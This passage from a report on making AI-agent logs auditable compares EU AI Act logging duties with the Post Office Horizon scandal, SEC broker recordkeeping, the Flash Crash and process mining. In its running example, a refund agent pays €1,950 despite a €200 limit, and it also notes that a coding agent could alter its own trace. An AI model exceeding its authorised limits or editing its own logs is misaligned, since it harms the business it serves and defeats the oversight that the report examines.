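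Neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 24970 prescribes a schema, meaning a fixed list of named fields. VDE notes that providers can implement logging in software, hardware or both. The annex to the ISO/IEC draft contains an information model, which is an example of a data structure, but the annex is informative, meaning providers may ignore it. Two hiring agents could both comply even if one logged a rejection as "reject" in a field called decision and the other logged it as 0 in outcome_code.

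This freedom is reasonable, since the Act covers both exam-marking software and parts of medical devices, and a list of fields that suited both would be either very short or full of blanks. In return, the drafts require the provider's technical documentation, where applicable, to specify the log's data structures and to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log. An auditor who found no entry for an approval could then check the documentation to see whether the provider had meant to log approvals, which isn't possible with custom fields in an OpenTelemetry trace.

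ISO/IEC 24970 has a separate clause on access. According to VDE's summary, governance rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. Third parties may have access only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion when they no longer need the data. The Act gives authorities access regardless of these conditions, but a rejected applicant's lawyer or an academic researcher would find them harder to meet.

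### Whether an official must be able to read the log

Article 12 requires traceability at a level "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", but doesn't mention the log's readers. Suppose an inspector asks the hiring agent's provider for the record of one rejection and receives 40 megabytes of JSON in which the relevant line is `"outcome_code": 0`. The provider has probably still met its duty to record if the log covers the right events.

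Article 13 contains a narrower duty to make logs interpretable, which applies to the provider's instructions and not to the log itself. The instructions must describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that allow deployers to interpret the logs. They must also be clear and comprehensible to deployers, so an employer's personnel department has a good argument that it should be able to follow them. An inspector could ask for the same instructions and use them to interpret the log.

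Article 21 requires the documentation that a provider gives an authority to be in an official EU language, such as Polish or French, that the authority can easily understand. It doesn't oblige anyone to translate JSON into prose, and the separate paragraph on the right of access to logs has no language requirement. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role, but the deployer can write that explanation without showing them any log.

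prEN 18229-1 comes closest to setting a test of readability. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Including an outside reader in the definition is an improvement over requiring only that a log exist.

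However, that reader must be able to verify fairly little. If refund agents were high-risk, an authority could verify that the agent that paid €1,950 was running the version on the market and was issuing refunds, as intended, and still not learn that the shop's limit was €200. The definition also leaves open how much expertise the authority may need to produce its account. The international draft recommends recording entries in a way that ensures they can be interpreted. One form of log it lists is "human-interpretable", which means developers, auditors or analysts can follow it without complex tools.

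The Act addresses the problem through Article 70, which requires member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies and data. This is reasonable, because a specialist can investigate a log in ways that no ready-made summary would allow. But it depends on governments hiring such people, and it doesn't help a judge or a works council. Some rules on securities trading and medical records do require records that people can read, so lawmakers evidently consider such a duty possible.

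### Six months, four years and data protection

Six months of logs is enough to investigate a fault that someone notices at once. Discrimination in hiring can take much longer to detect, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision. Suppose an agent invites 20% of men to interview and 15% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor would need records of about 900 applicants of each sex. An employer with 75 female applicants a month would need a year to reach 900 women. If it deleted its logs after six months, the auditor would never have more than half the records needed.

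The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but it also requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose. prEN 18229-1 partly defines that period. If the harm in any identified hazardous situation is irreversible, the logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. A provider would have to estimate how long that takes and defend the estimate. Losing a job opportunity may or may not count as irreversible, and companies will have an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

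The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for longer than logs. Under Article 18, they must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in 2032 could therefore have a complete specification of the hiring agent's log format but none of its logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than its purpose requires, though it sets no fixed period. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. An employer that wanted to keep every CV for five years in case of a lawsuit would need to justify doing so for thousands of people who will never sue, and the stored CVs would be a target for theft.

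The drafts mention de-identification, which removes the link between data and the person it describes. This protects applicants but can spoil the log as evidence. Applicants who complain can't find their entries in a log without names or identifiers, and an auditor can't test for sex discrimination if the log no longer records applicants' sex. A better compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The employer could delete the CVs after a year but keep the score, the rule version, the approval and a coded identifier for longer, and store the key to the code separately. Coded records are still personal data while someone holds the key, so the employer would have to justify keeping them longer.

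California requires employers to keep records for much longer. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required them to keep automated-decision data for four years, twice the previous period for employment records. The data include whatever an automated system used or produced in a decision about an applicant or employee, and any data used to customise the system for that employer. The four years start when the record is created or the decision is made, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

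People in California generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so records kept for four years should outlast that limit. The EU minimum isn't tied to the time people have to bring a claim. But California's rule covers records that an employer creates or receives and doesn't require the software to record events automatically, so an employer there could keep every CV and score for the full four years and still have no record of the steps the agent took between them.

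## The Post Office Horizon case: logs that courts could not interpret

Keeping a log for years is little help to people who can't obtain it or to a court that doesn't know how it was put together. Both problems contributed to the UK's Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongfully convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, of stealing. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* attributes the convictions to Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, which made it look as though money was missing from the sub-postmasters' branches. Horizon was not an AI agent, but a court and a public inquiry have examined its logs closely, including how Fujitsu's staff prepared them for trials.

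### From a shortfall to a prosecution

Every four or five weeks, a sub-postmaster must check the branch's cash and stock against the amounts Horizon calculates from its record of transactions. If the branch holds less, it has a shortfall. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, maintained that shortfalls came from carelessness, fault or crime in the branch.

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. Mr Latif, a sub-postmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals using the usual steps and the money had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office answered that this could not happen if he had followed the steps, but the judge believed him.

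Fujitsu held most of the records that could have settled such disputes.

| Record | Who could see it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Branch reports and transaction logs | The sub-postmaster, for 42 days and later 60 | Individual transactions, but often not why the accounts were wrong |
| Full audit store | Fujitsu | Each key pressed in the branch |
| ARQ extract | Fujitsu, the Post Office and, in a court case, the defence | Selected fields from the audit store |
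| Known-error log and support tickets | Fujitsu, and the claimants once they had sued | Which faults Fujitsu knew about, and when they occurred |
| Log of remote access by support staff | Fujitsu | Nothing before 2009; until July 2015, only when staff logged on and off |

Sub-postmasters could print their own logs, but only on till rolls. A Post Office witness used the length of the courtroom to show how long one day's roll from a busy branch would be.

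### The full audit store

Horizon's audit store was a "write once, read many" archive, so staff could read entries but not change them. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for this data and pay for requests above a yearly allowance. It usually relied on management data instead, including reports from a system called Credence.

At the Lepton branch in 2012, Credence data indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He denied it, but paid the Post Office the money and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. The judge noted that the error would not have come out if the sub-postmaster had paid and let the matter drop.

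The Post Office's barrister argued that it was unrealistic to "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. Fraser accepted that routine corrections didn't require opening it, but could think of no sensible reason not to consult it in a dispute with a sub-postmaster. He was surely right about that, but his description of the audit data as complete and accurate is more doubtful, since he mentions gaps and duplicates in the store in the same judgment.

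*Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) later gave the inquiry more detail about the gaps. In 2001, staff discovered that they could not read the tapes covering six days in August 2000 at either of two data centres. A courier then lost one of the tapes. Fujitsu found copies of about two thirds of the missing data and later paid the Post Office £150,000 to settle the matter.

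Each archived file also had a checksum, a value calculated from its contents. Fujitsu stored the checksum separately and recalculated it when it retrieved the file. Like a hash chain, the checksum could reveal a later change to the file, but not that a transaction had never reached the archive. A fault found in 2007 could keep transactions out of the archive.

A program that ran after 7pm could lock a branch's transaction record for 30 seconds. If the sub-postmaster was balancing the accounts on the same terminal, Horizon tried for ten seconds to save the result, then discarded it. The sub-postmaster saw no warning, and the balancing appeared to have worked. Horizon recorded the failure in a separate event log, but Fujitsu began checking that log for its court evidence only after investigating the fault in 2008.

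Fujitsu told the Post Office about the fault in January 2009 and drafted an explanation for its standard witness statement. A Post Office casework manager replied the same day that the two new paragraphs should be left out, and that the Post Office could deal with any issues if they arose. Fujitsu checked the event logs for 195 requests, found 27 cases that needed analysis, and concluded that the fault had not affected transactions or balancing in any of them. The revised witness statement did not mention the fault. Fujitsu's conclusion may have been right, but the defence could not have its own expert test it.

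### What the extracts left out

For prosecutions, Fujitsu supplied extracts known as ARQs, after the Audit Record Query form used to request them. Rajbinder Sangha, who processed these requests at Fujitsu, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in 2024 that the job was to extract the data and send it back to the Post Office. Under the 2005 procedure, an analyst restored the archived files, selected fields, exported them to a spreadsheet and sent the spreadsheet by post on a CD. The usual fields included the user, counter, time, product, quantity and value, but a reader could not tell from any of these whether the software had failed.

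Fujitsu's engineers could work from fuller data. John Simpkins, a Fujitsu employee, told the inquiry that his team received audit data "in the basic raw form", The Independent reported. Patterson concedes that Fujitsu cannot confirm that an extract alone was enough for a sub-postmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

Entries could also go missing during extraction. In 2003, an analyst retrieved a month of data for the Forest Gate branch at once, which exceeded the server's available space. The server dropped 11,135 entries at random, affecting ten days. The analyst then gave a witness statement about the data. The omission emerged in 2004 because she was unavailable for the trial and a colleague had to extract the data again. Nobody could have detected the omission from the spreadsheet alone. The missing entries in Microsoft's audit log were similarly undetectable without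 knowing which actions had taken place.

Extracts were still unreliable twenty years later. In August 2023, Fujitsu supplied data for an appeal by the former sub-postmaster of the Apex Corner branch. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard that the request included March and April 2008. The Independent reported evidence from Fujitsu developer Gerald Barnes that thirteen transactions were missing.

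Comparing an extract with its source is possible only if the source survives. The inquiry asked Fujitsu for the raw data behind one day of a spreadsheet that the Post Office had disclosed to Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster it was suing. Fujitsu had deleted the archived data under its seven-year retention policy. It found a CD with three weeks of raw data from the branch, but those weeks did not include the day the inquiry had asked about.

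### Duplicated entries and who learned of them

Horizon sometimes archived the same transaction twice because its designers preferred a duplicate to a lost record. The original retrieval software removed the duplicates, but the replacement Fujitsu introduced in January 2010 did not. In June 2010, an analyst, Penny Thomas, noticed duplicates in an extract.

The extracts also lacked the sequence number that would have identified a duplicate. A reader couldn't safely delete matching rows, because genuine transactions could look the same in the spreadsheet if a customer posted several identical items. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, warned colleagues that any detailed analysis of a branch's finances would give incorrect results if the analyst didn't realise there were duplicates. For example, an accountant who counted a £300 cash deposit twice would overstate the cash the branch should hold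 by £300.

Fujitsu identified 112 affected extracts, 12 of which were involved in two court cases. It did not know whether there had been a court case for 76 of them. Its commercial director wrote to a colleague that he didn't want to tell the Post Office that it couldn't rely on branch numbers, or that sub-postmasters might complain more. Jenkins replied in the same discussion that Fujitsu needed to tell the Post Office as soon as possible because the extracts were evidence in prosecutions.

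It did so on 30 June, nine days after Thomas reported the fault. In her email, *Duplicatation of Transaction Records in ARQ Returns* (Thomas, 2010), she estimated that about 35% of extracts since the change might contain duplicates. The two companies then added an explanation to the standard witness statement, and Jenkins signed a separate one for the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster. Some defendants could therefore learn of the problem through witness statements, but Patterson describes no general notice to sub-postmasters.

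Fujitsu corrected the software that summer, but duplicates appeared again in 2014. This time a Post Office manager noticed them first. Fujitsu compared five of the duplicates with their originals and told her it was "almost certain" that the rest were identical too.

An extract therefore needs a record of what the person preparing it requested, which fields and entries they left out, whether the software removed anything, and how many entries the source and the extract each contain. At Forest Gate, comparing those two counts could have exposed the 11,135 missing entries before anyone signed a witness statement.

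### Known faults and remote access

When Fujitsu's support staff identified a fault, they described it in a known-error log. In the entry for the evening lock, they noted that the program ran only on a branch's first counter and that sub-postmasters working after 7pm should use another. A defence expert could have used that entry to check whether a disputed balance came from the first counter in the evening. Without it, the expert would have had to find the fault independently.

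The Post Office initially played down the relevance of the known-error log and the support tickets, according to Fraser. Both turned out to be among the best evidence in the case. In a 2006 ticket, a support specialist wrote that a problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 known-error entries in September 2019, months after the trial ended, so neither side's expert could use them.

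But a known-error log is the developer's account and can be wrong about the cause. Fraser found tickets in which Fujitsu's staff had ruled out user error and then closed the case under a misleading closure code. Investigators should have the underlying reports as well as the system's log and the known-error log, so that they can check the developer's explanations.

Remote access was a more basic problem because it cast doubt on who had made an entry. Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. The system's chief architect confirmed in court that an inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu had kept the extent of this access secret, which led the Post Office to make misleading public statements.

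Staff used one powerful support role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but the experts could not establish what the staff had done each time. Until July 2015, the log of such access recorded only when someone logged on and off, and even after that it wasn't useful evidence. A sub-postmaster who denied making a transaction could be telling the truth but have no way to show who had made it. A usable log would record each change support staff made, under their own identities.

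### The presumption that the computer was right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common-law presumption. According to Computer Weekly, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required proof that the computer was operating properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current position to a 1999 act, passed shortly before the Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches.

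A defendant can challenge the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The side relying on the evidence must then prove that the software worked, as the Expert Witness Institute explains. But a sub-postmaster affected by the evening lock would have seen a screen showing that the balancing had succeeded. Fujitsu held the event log and the known-error entry and could interpret them, but it was assisting the prosecution. To challenge the presumption, the defendant would have needed to know that these records existed, obtain them and find someone who could interpret them.

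Probable Futures, a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, attributes miscarriages of justice to the presumption that computers work correctly. It also warns that reform will need money, including for training judges. The Ministry of Justice reasonably points out that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device works, even the clock in a car park's ticket machine. A narrower duty to disclose known faults and gaps would have helped sub-postmasters more than a general certificate that Horizon was reliable, because Fujitsu might well have signed such a certificate.

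The ministry asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. Its page still listed the exercise as a "closed call for evidence" in September 2026, and the presumption seems to remain in force. *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (Home Office, 2026), published in July 2026, is part of a separate reform of the rules on disclosing material in criminal cases.

The ministry proposed a reform that would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. An agent's trace contains both. The amount in a refund request is a recording of what the agent sent, whereas a summary of earlier messages is text that a model wrote. If a court treated the whole trace as a recording, such a reform might not apply to it, even though traces can lose entries in many of the same ways as Horizon's extracts.

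### How far the comparison with agents goes

The closest parallel between Horizon and agents is remote access. If the shop's refund agent worked under an employee's login, and the payment log recorded her name for a refund she never saw, she would be in much the same position as a sub-postmaster whose accounts contained a transaction Fujitsu had inserted. Railway's log of the PocketOS deletion probably has the same weakness. The shop's engineers could cause similar confusion by using the agent's key to rerun a failed refund by hand.

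A list of known faults would be less useful for agents than for Horizon. Horizon's evening lock required a particular counter and time of day, so an investigator could check whether a branch met those conditions. Bugs in an agent's scaffold or tools can be just as specific, but a model's weaknesses are often probabilistic. An entry such as "sometimes relies on outdated documents" would apply to thousands of runs without explaining any particular one.

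Disputes about Horizon were also simpler in one respect, because a record of the keys the sub-postmaster pressed could settle whether he had reversed the £76.09 payment. In the refund case, everyone might agree that the agent sent €1,950 but disagree about whether the shop's rules allowed it, and even a perfect record of the agent's actions would not resolve that.

The shop also has more control than a sub-postmaster had, because it can keep its own copy of the agent's log from the first day and arrange access to the provider's records in its contract. Its customers can do neither, so if the shop accused one of them of tricking the agent into paying €1,950, that customer would probably see only the extract the shop chose to produce.

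## Financial audit: trading records and studies of event logs

Unlike the EU AI Act, US securities law requires broker-dealers (firms that trade shares and other securities for customers or for themselves) to supply records that people can read. Financial auditors have a long-standing test of whether an outsider can follow someone else's work, and researchers have tried out software that searches a company's whole log for payments that broke the rules. Much of this should apply to AI agents, but some of it works only because a company makes purchases in the same few steps every time.

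### Readable copies under Rule 17a-4

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer's electronic recordkeeping system to be able to produce copies of records in both a "human readable format" and a "reasonably usable electronic format". The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes the second as a format compatible with commonly used software. Inspectors can therefore read individual trade records directly and analyze large numbers of them in a spreadsheet.

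The rule doesn't define "human readable", and a printout of `"outcome_code": 0` might qualify. The duty to produce readable records works for brokers because a companion rule, 17a-3, specifies much of what those records contain. A broker's daily blotter, for example, must list all purchases and sales of securities, all securities received and delivered, and all cash paid in and out, so inspectors know what they should find in it. A duty to make agents' logs readable would achieve less without a similar list of required contents.

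Brokers must also have an executive or an outside party with access to the system sign a promise to the regulator to download records if the firm fails to do so. The executive can appoint up to two deputies and three specialists to help. A company that runs agents could easily do the same, so that a named person could retrieve a trace even if the engineer who built the scaffold had left.

Rule 17a-4 also requires brokers to keep every compliance and procedures manual, including revisions, until three years after they stop using it. The refund trace had no such record. If the shop had kept dated copies of its refund policies, an auditor could have found both the €2,000 limit and the €200 limit that replaced it.

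Another provision lets brokers regenerate certain reports on unusual customer activity when an inspector asks, instead of storing them. If a system change alters a report's original format, the broker must attach a record explaining each change that affected it. Auditors who search two years of OpenTelemetry traces would benefit from a similar note about renamed fields.

### How the audit-trail alternative works

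Brokers once had to keep all their electronic records in "write once, read many" storage, which Horizon's audit store also used. Since 2023, they have been able to choose a system that allows changes, provided it keeps a history of every modification and deletion, with the date and time and, where applicable, who made it. The history must also contain enough information to recreate the original record.

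Suppose a clerk corrects a trade from 1,000 shares to 100 at ten past four. The live record now shows 100, and its history contains the old quantity, the time of the change and the clerk's identifier. An inspector who doubts the correction can restore the original record and ask the clerk about it.

The SEC made this change partly because hardly anyone used the unalterable copies. Many firms kept them only to satisfy the rule and ran their business on other systems, which were easier to search. They usually answered inspectors' requests from those everyday systems, and SEC staff typically asked for the unalterable copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record. Similarly, if a company protects its agents' logs with a hash chain, investigators will probably work from whichever copy is easiest to search, so that copy needs to be reliable as well.

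Several trade associations wanted a looser rule that required only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because such a rule wouldn't set a "specific and testable outcome". Under the rule it adopted, an inspector can pick a changed record and ask for the original. Regulators could test an agent's log in the same way without prescribing a particular technology.

The alternative has gaps as a model for agents, though. Like a hash chain, the history can't reveal a trade that never entered the system. It also covers only the final records that SEC rules require. A broker's software may update the blotter's data all day, but the firm needs a history only for the finished daily record. An agent's intermediate steps, such as the refund agent's policy search, look more like those updates than a finished record.

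The SEC also relaxed the requirement to identify who made a change. Its proposal would have required an individual's name in every case, but a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make the changes. The final rule requires the time of automated changes but not the identity of the software. This omission matters little for a program that runs every night, but if five agents can edit a customer's account, an auditor needs to know which one made a change.

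### The experienced auditor with no connection to the work

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires auditors' working papers to enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The PCAOB took the idea of the experienced-auditor test from the US government's auditing standard, and keeps the test in the version of *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

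Although the standard doesn't apply to clients' records, a company could use the same test on its agents' logs. It could give the log of one run to an auditor from another firm and ask what the agent did, on what information and under which rule. If the auditor had to ask an engineer, the log would fail. The refund trace would fail even with content capture on, because it doesn't contain the €200 limit. The test might take an afternoon, and it would be best to run it before anything goes wrong.

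An experienced auditor won't accept a bare tick in a box, and the PCAOB likewise wants documents to support the steps that an auditor has initialled on a checklist. A log entry reading "policy check passed" would need to be supported by the policy itself. But an experienced auditor also knows what a ledger is and can work through a spreadsheet, so a log that satisfies one might still be useless to a customer or a judge.

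The PCAOB cut the maximum time auditors have to assemble their final set of papers from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies investigating an agent may have even less time, since Railway keeps log entries for only 48 hours on its cheapest plans.

### The Flash Crash and records that did not join up

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered. Federal regulators concluded that one large investor's automated program had set off the crash by selling E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*).

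According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to hedge shares it already held. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 900. If volume rose to 40,000, the target would be 3,600, even if the price was collapsing.

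Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the preliminary study used data on more than 19 billion shares, as well as quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange for every millisecond of the day. About 250 firms traded E-Minis in the hour under investigation, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The preliminary report had already singled out one firm that only sold between 2.32pm and 2.51pm.

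That report came out twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The full findings followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page from the CFTC, the US futures regulator. Some of that time presumably went on economic analysis, which better records wouldn't have shortened. But regulators also had to "cobble together disparate data" (SEC, 2012, *Consolidated Audit Trail*) from systems that could be incomplete, inaccurate, late or hard to access.

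The SEC's remedy was a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* links the rule to the SEC's experience of the crash, but the SEC proposed it only 20 days afterwards, so it had probably been working on the idea already. According to the SEC's summary, the rule requires a system that tracks each order across all US stock and options markets, from creation through any routing, change, cancellation or execution.

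Tracking an order across firms is difficult because each firm may give it a different number. A customer's order for 5,000 shares might go to one broker, then to a second that splits it between two exchanges. The audit trail therefore needs linked identifiers that connect each firm's report to the one before it. It also needs synchronised clocks, because if the first broker's clock runs two seconds fast, an exchange can appear to have filled the order before the customer placed it. The plan for the audit trail requires a written assessment of clock synchronisation standards, according to a supporting statement by the SEC (2020).

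Agent logs need both shared identifiers and synchronized clocks. The refund involved the shop's scaffold, its search tool and the payment company, and each could have used its own identifier and clock. Wisp's investigation of its wiped database relied partly on a 72-second gap between a command and the first new user record. If the developer's laptop clock had been two minutes fast, the record would have seemed to come before the command.

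The audit trail would not have covered the whole crash even if it had existed in 2010. The rule applies to stocks and listed options, but E-Minis are futures, which a different agency regulates. Order records would also have shown a long series of sales but not the instruction to ignore the price, which was a setting in the investor's program. An investigator would have needed that setting to understand the sales, much as the refund auditor needs the policy page.

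Joining the records afterwards was expensive. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* says the SEC estimated early on that the system would cost about $4 billion to build and $2.1 billion a year to run, though some firms thought it could cost far less. The broker TD Ameritrade expected to spend $1.25 million initially on its own part. GAO's *Consolidated Audit Trail* lists better reconstruction of market-wide events among the benefits the SEC expected. The White House's budget office approved the plan's reporting requirements only in 2017. A shop that is still writing its refund agent can avoid most of the work of joining records later by sending the payment company an order number that also appears in the agent's log.

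### Process mining in a bank's purchasing records

When records are linked, auditors can use software to check every transaction. One method, process mining, reconstructs a company's "real processes (as opposed to assumed processes)" from its logs (*How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*). Its basic form needs only three columns: the case an event belongs to, the activity and the time. The table shows two invented purchases.

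| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase 501 | Order created | Monday 09:10 |
| Purchase 501 | Order approved | Monday 11:42 |
| Purchase 501 | Invoice received | Thursday 10:05 |
| Purchase 501 | Invoice paid | Friday 15:30 |
| Purchase 502 | Order created | Monday 09:25 |
| Purchase 502 | Invoice received | Wednesday 14:20 |
| Purchase 502 | Invoice paid | Thursday 09:00 |

The software groups the rows by case, sorts each group by time and counts how often each sequence occurs. Purchase 502 stands out because it has a payment but no approval. If the log also has an employee column, the software can check whether one person both created and approved an order, which would violate segregation of duties, a common safeguard against fraud.

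In *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2012) applied process mining to purchasing data from a major European bank. They found payments made without approval, breaches of the segregation of duties and breaches of the bank's internal procedures. The bank's internal auditors had not detected any of these.

*The case for process mining in auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2013) argues that process mining is valuable partly because it covers all of the data, whereas auditors often test a sample. If one purchase in a thousand lacks approval, a random sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including an unapproved purchase. Software that reads every purchase will find them all, provided the log records approvals properly.

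That condition matters because the software can detect only that an entry is missing. A manager might have approved the order by email, or the purchase might have been exempt, so an auditor has to follow up each case before calling it a breach.

*Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, says that the most important feature of an event log is that the system records data automatically and independently of the person under audit. A clerk who skips an approval can leave a false note in the file, but usually can't change the system's timestamp for the payment.

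When software tests every transaction, people must still review the ones it flags. Suppose it checks 50,000 refunds and flags 2% of them. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 flagged refunds would take one reviewer about four weeks. Sorting them by type helps because the reviewer can deal with similar cases together. In *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans ran four separate analyses on a real company's full log, looking for unusual sequences of steps, breaches of the segregation of duties, employees involved in several possible violations, and problems in the timestamps. An auditor could start with an employee who appears in the results of more than one analysis.

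Someone still has to choose which analyses to run. In an interview for the BPM Conference, Jans said that producing several different views of a process is currently very expensive. She thought auditors would benefit from clear advice on which views to use for which questions.

### Applying the method to agents

Process mining could have caught the €1,950 refund. The auditor would take the €200 limit from the shop's rules and search the log for every refund above it without earlier approval. The search would work even though the agent had read the wrong policy page, because the limit wouldn't come from the trace. The auditor wouldn't have to read any of the agent's text, as long as the log recorded amounts and approvals as separate fields.

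Searching for unusual sequences is less promising in agent logs. Most purchases go through similar steps, so a rare sequence deserves attention. But an agent may look up the order first in one run and the policy first in the next, or search the policy three times because the first results were poor. If nearly every run has its own sequence, an unusual one isn't suspicious. Auditors could instead check only the steps that the business controls, such as the refund request, the approval and the payment. A large refund should still be approved before it is paid, however the agent reached its decision.

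Other checks depend on assumptions about people. An auditor might ask why a clerk paid invoices at three on a Sunday morning, but agents work at all hours. Segregation of duties is also a weaker safeguard if one agent requests a refund and another approves it after reading the same outdated page. The log would contain two names, so the check would pass even though both agents had made the same mistake. If the agents shared a key, the software couldn't tell them apart.

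Auditors also can't assume that the log is independent of the agent. The scaffold usually writes the trace, so the refund agent probably couldn't alter it, but a coding agent with permission to edit files on the same computer might be able to.

The three-column structure also causes problems when an event concerns several things at once. Suppose a customer complains about the same order in two separate conversations, and the agent refunds it both times. The second refund is obvious if the auditor treats each order as a case, but easy to miss if each conversation is a case, because both conversations look normal. But grouping events by order could hide a problem with one conversation that covered three orders.

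OCEL 2.0, a format that process-mining researchers published in 2023, can link each event to any number of objects, so a log's designer doesn't have to choose just one. It can also label each object's role in the event. A refund could be linked to an order, a payment, a conversation and a policy. The format can also record changes to an object's values over time, such as a policy limit that was €2,000 until a certain date and €200 after that. An auditor could then search for refunds that exceeded the limit in force on the day they were issued.

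That would improve on the refund trace, but the shop would first have to record the policy as an object. OCEL 2.0 specifies how events and objects are related, but it doesn't define a standard name for an approval or a refund. An analyst could query the file, but someone not trained to do so would need the results in another form, such as a short decision record for each refund.

### What FINRA has told brokers about agents

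Brokers are starting to use agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, warned in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) that agents can be difficult to audit because complicated, multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to monitor its access to systems and data.

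For generative AI more broadly, FINRA mentioned storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. Stored prompts could show what information an agent was acting on, if they included the results of its tool calls. FINRA's list doesn't include the version of the firm's own rules that applied, but brokers should already have that because Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep old manuals.

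In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, FINRA's Greg Ruppert described AI agents that member firms were beginning to explore, including some that detect fraud, some that watch for market manipulation, and some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. Ruppert notes that the post creates no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* presents it as an invitation to firms to share their approaches.

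FINRA went further in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, warning that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that act with little or no human checking (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggestions for agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

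The last suggestion would prevent many of the most serious mistakes and leave investigators less to reconstruct. But it seems hard to apply to the trading agents on Ruppert's list, which need access to a trading system to do their job. Firms that use them will depend more on the logs.

It is also unclear whether an agent's log must meet the standards in Rule 17a-4, which covers records that brokers have a legal duty to keep. In *AI compliance*, a law firm's podcast from September (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), Robert Cruz of Smarsh said the question of what those duties are for AI "still is on the table". Smarsh sells products for storing such records, so it has an interest in the answer. An order that an agent places would presumably need the same records as any other order. The trace showing why the agent placed it might not count as a required record, in which case Rule 17a-4 wouldn't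 oblige the broker to keep it or make it readable.

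## Medical audit: readable trails and explained accesses

A drug maker's electronic audit trail should show whether anyone changed the data about a medicine, such as a test result, while a hospital's electronic access log should help establish whether the person who opened a patient's record had a proper reason. Medicines regulators require trails that people can read, as the SEC does for brokers' records, and they expect someone to read them. A large hospital produces far too many log entries for people to read, so two researchers tried to attach a reason to each entry automatically.

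### Part 11 and Annex 11

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers the electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires from drug factories and clinical trials. The regulation's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires companies to be able to give inspectors accurate and complete copies in both human-readable and electronic form. Their systems must also keep secure, time-stamped audit trails of when operators create, modify or delete a record, and a change must not "obscure previously recorded information".

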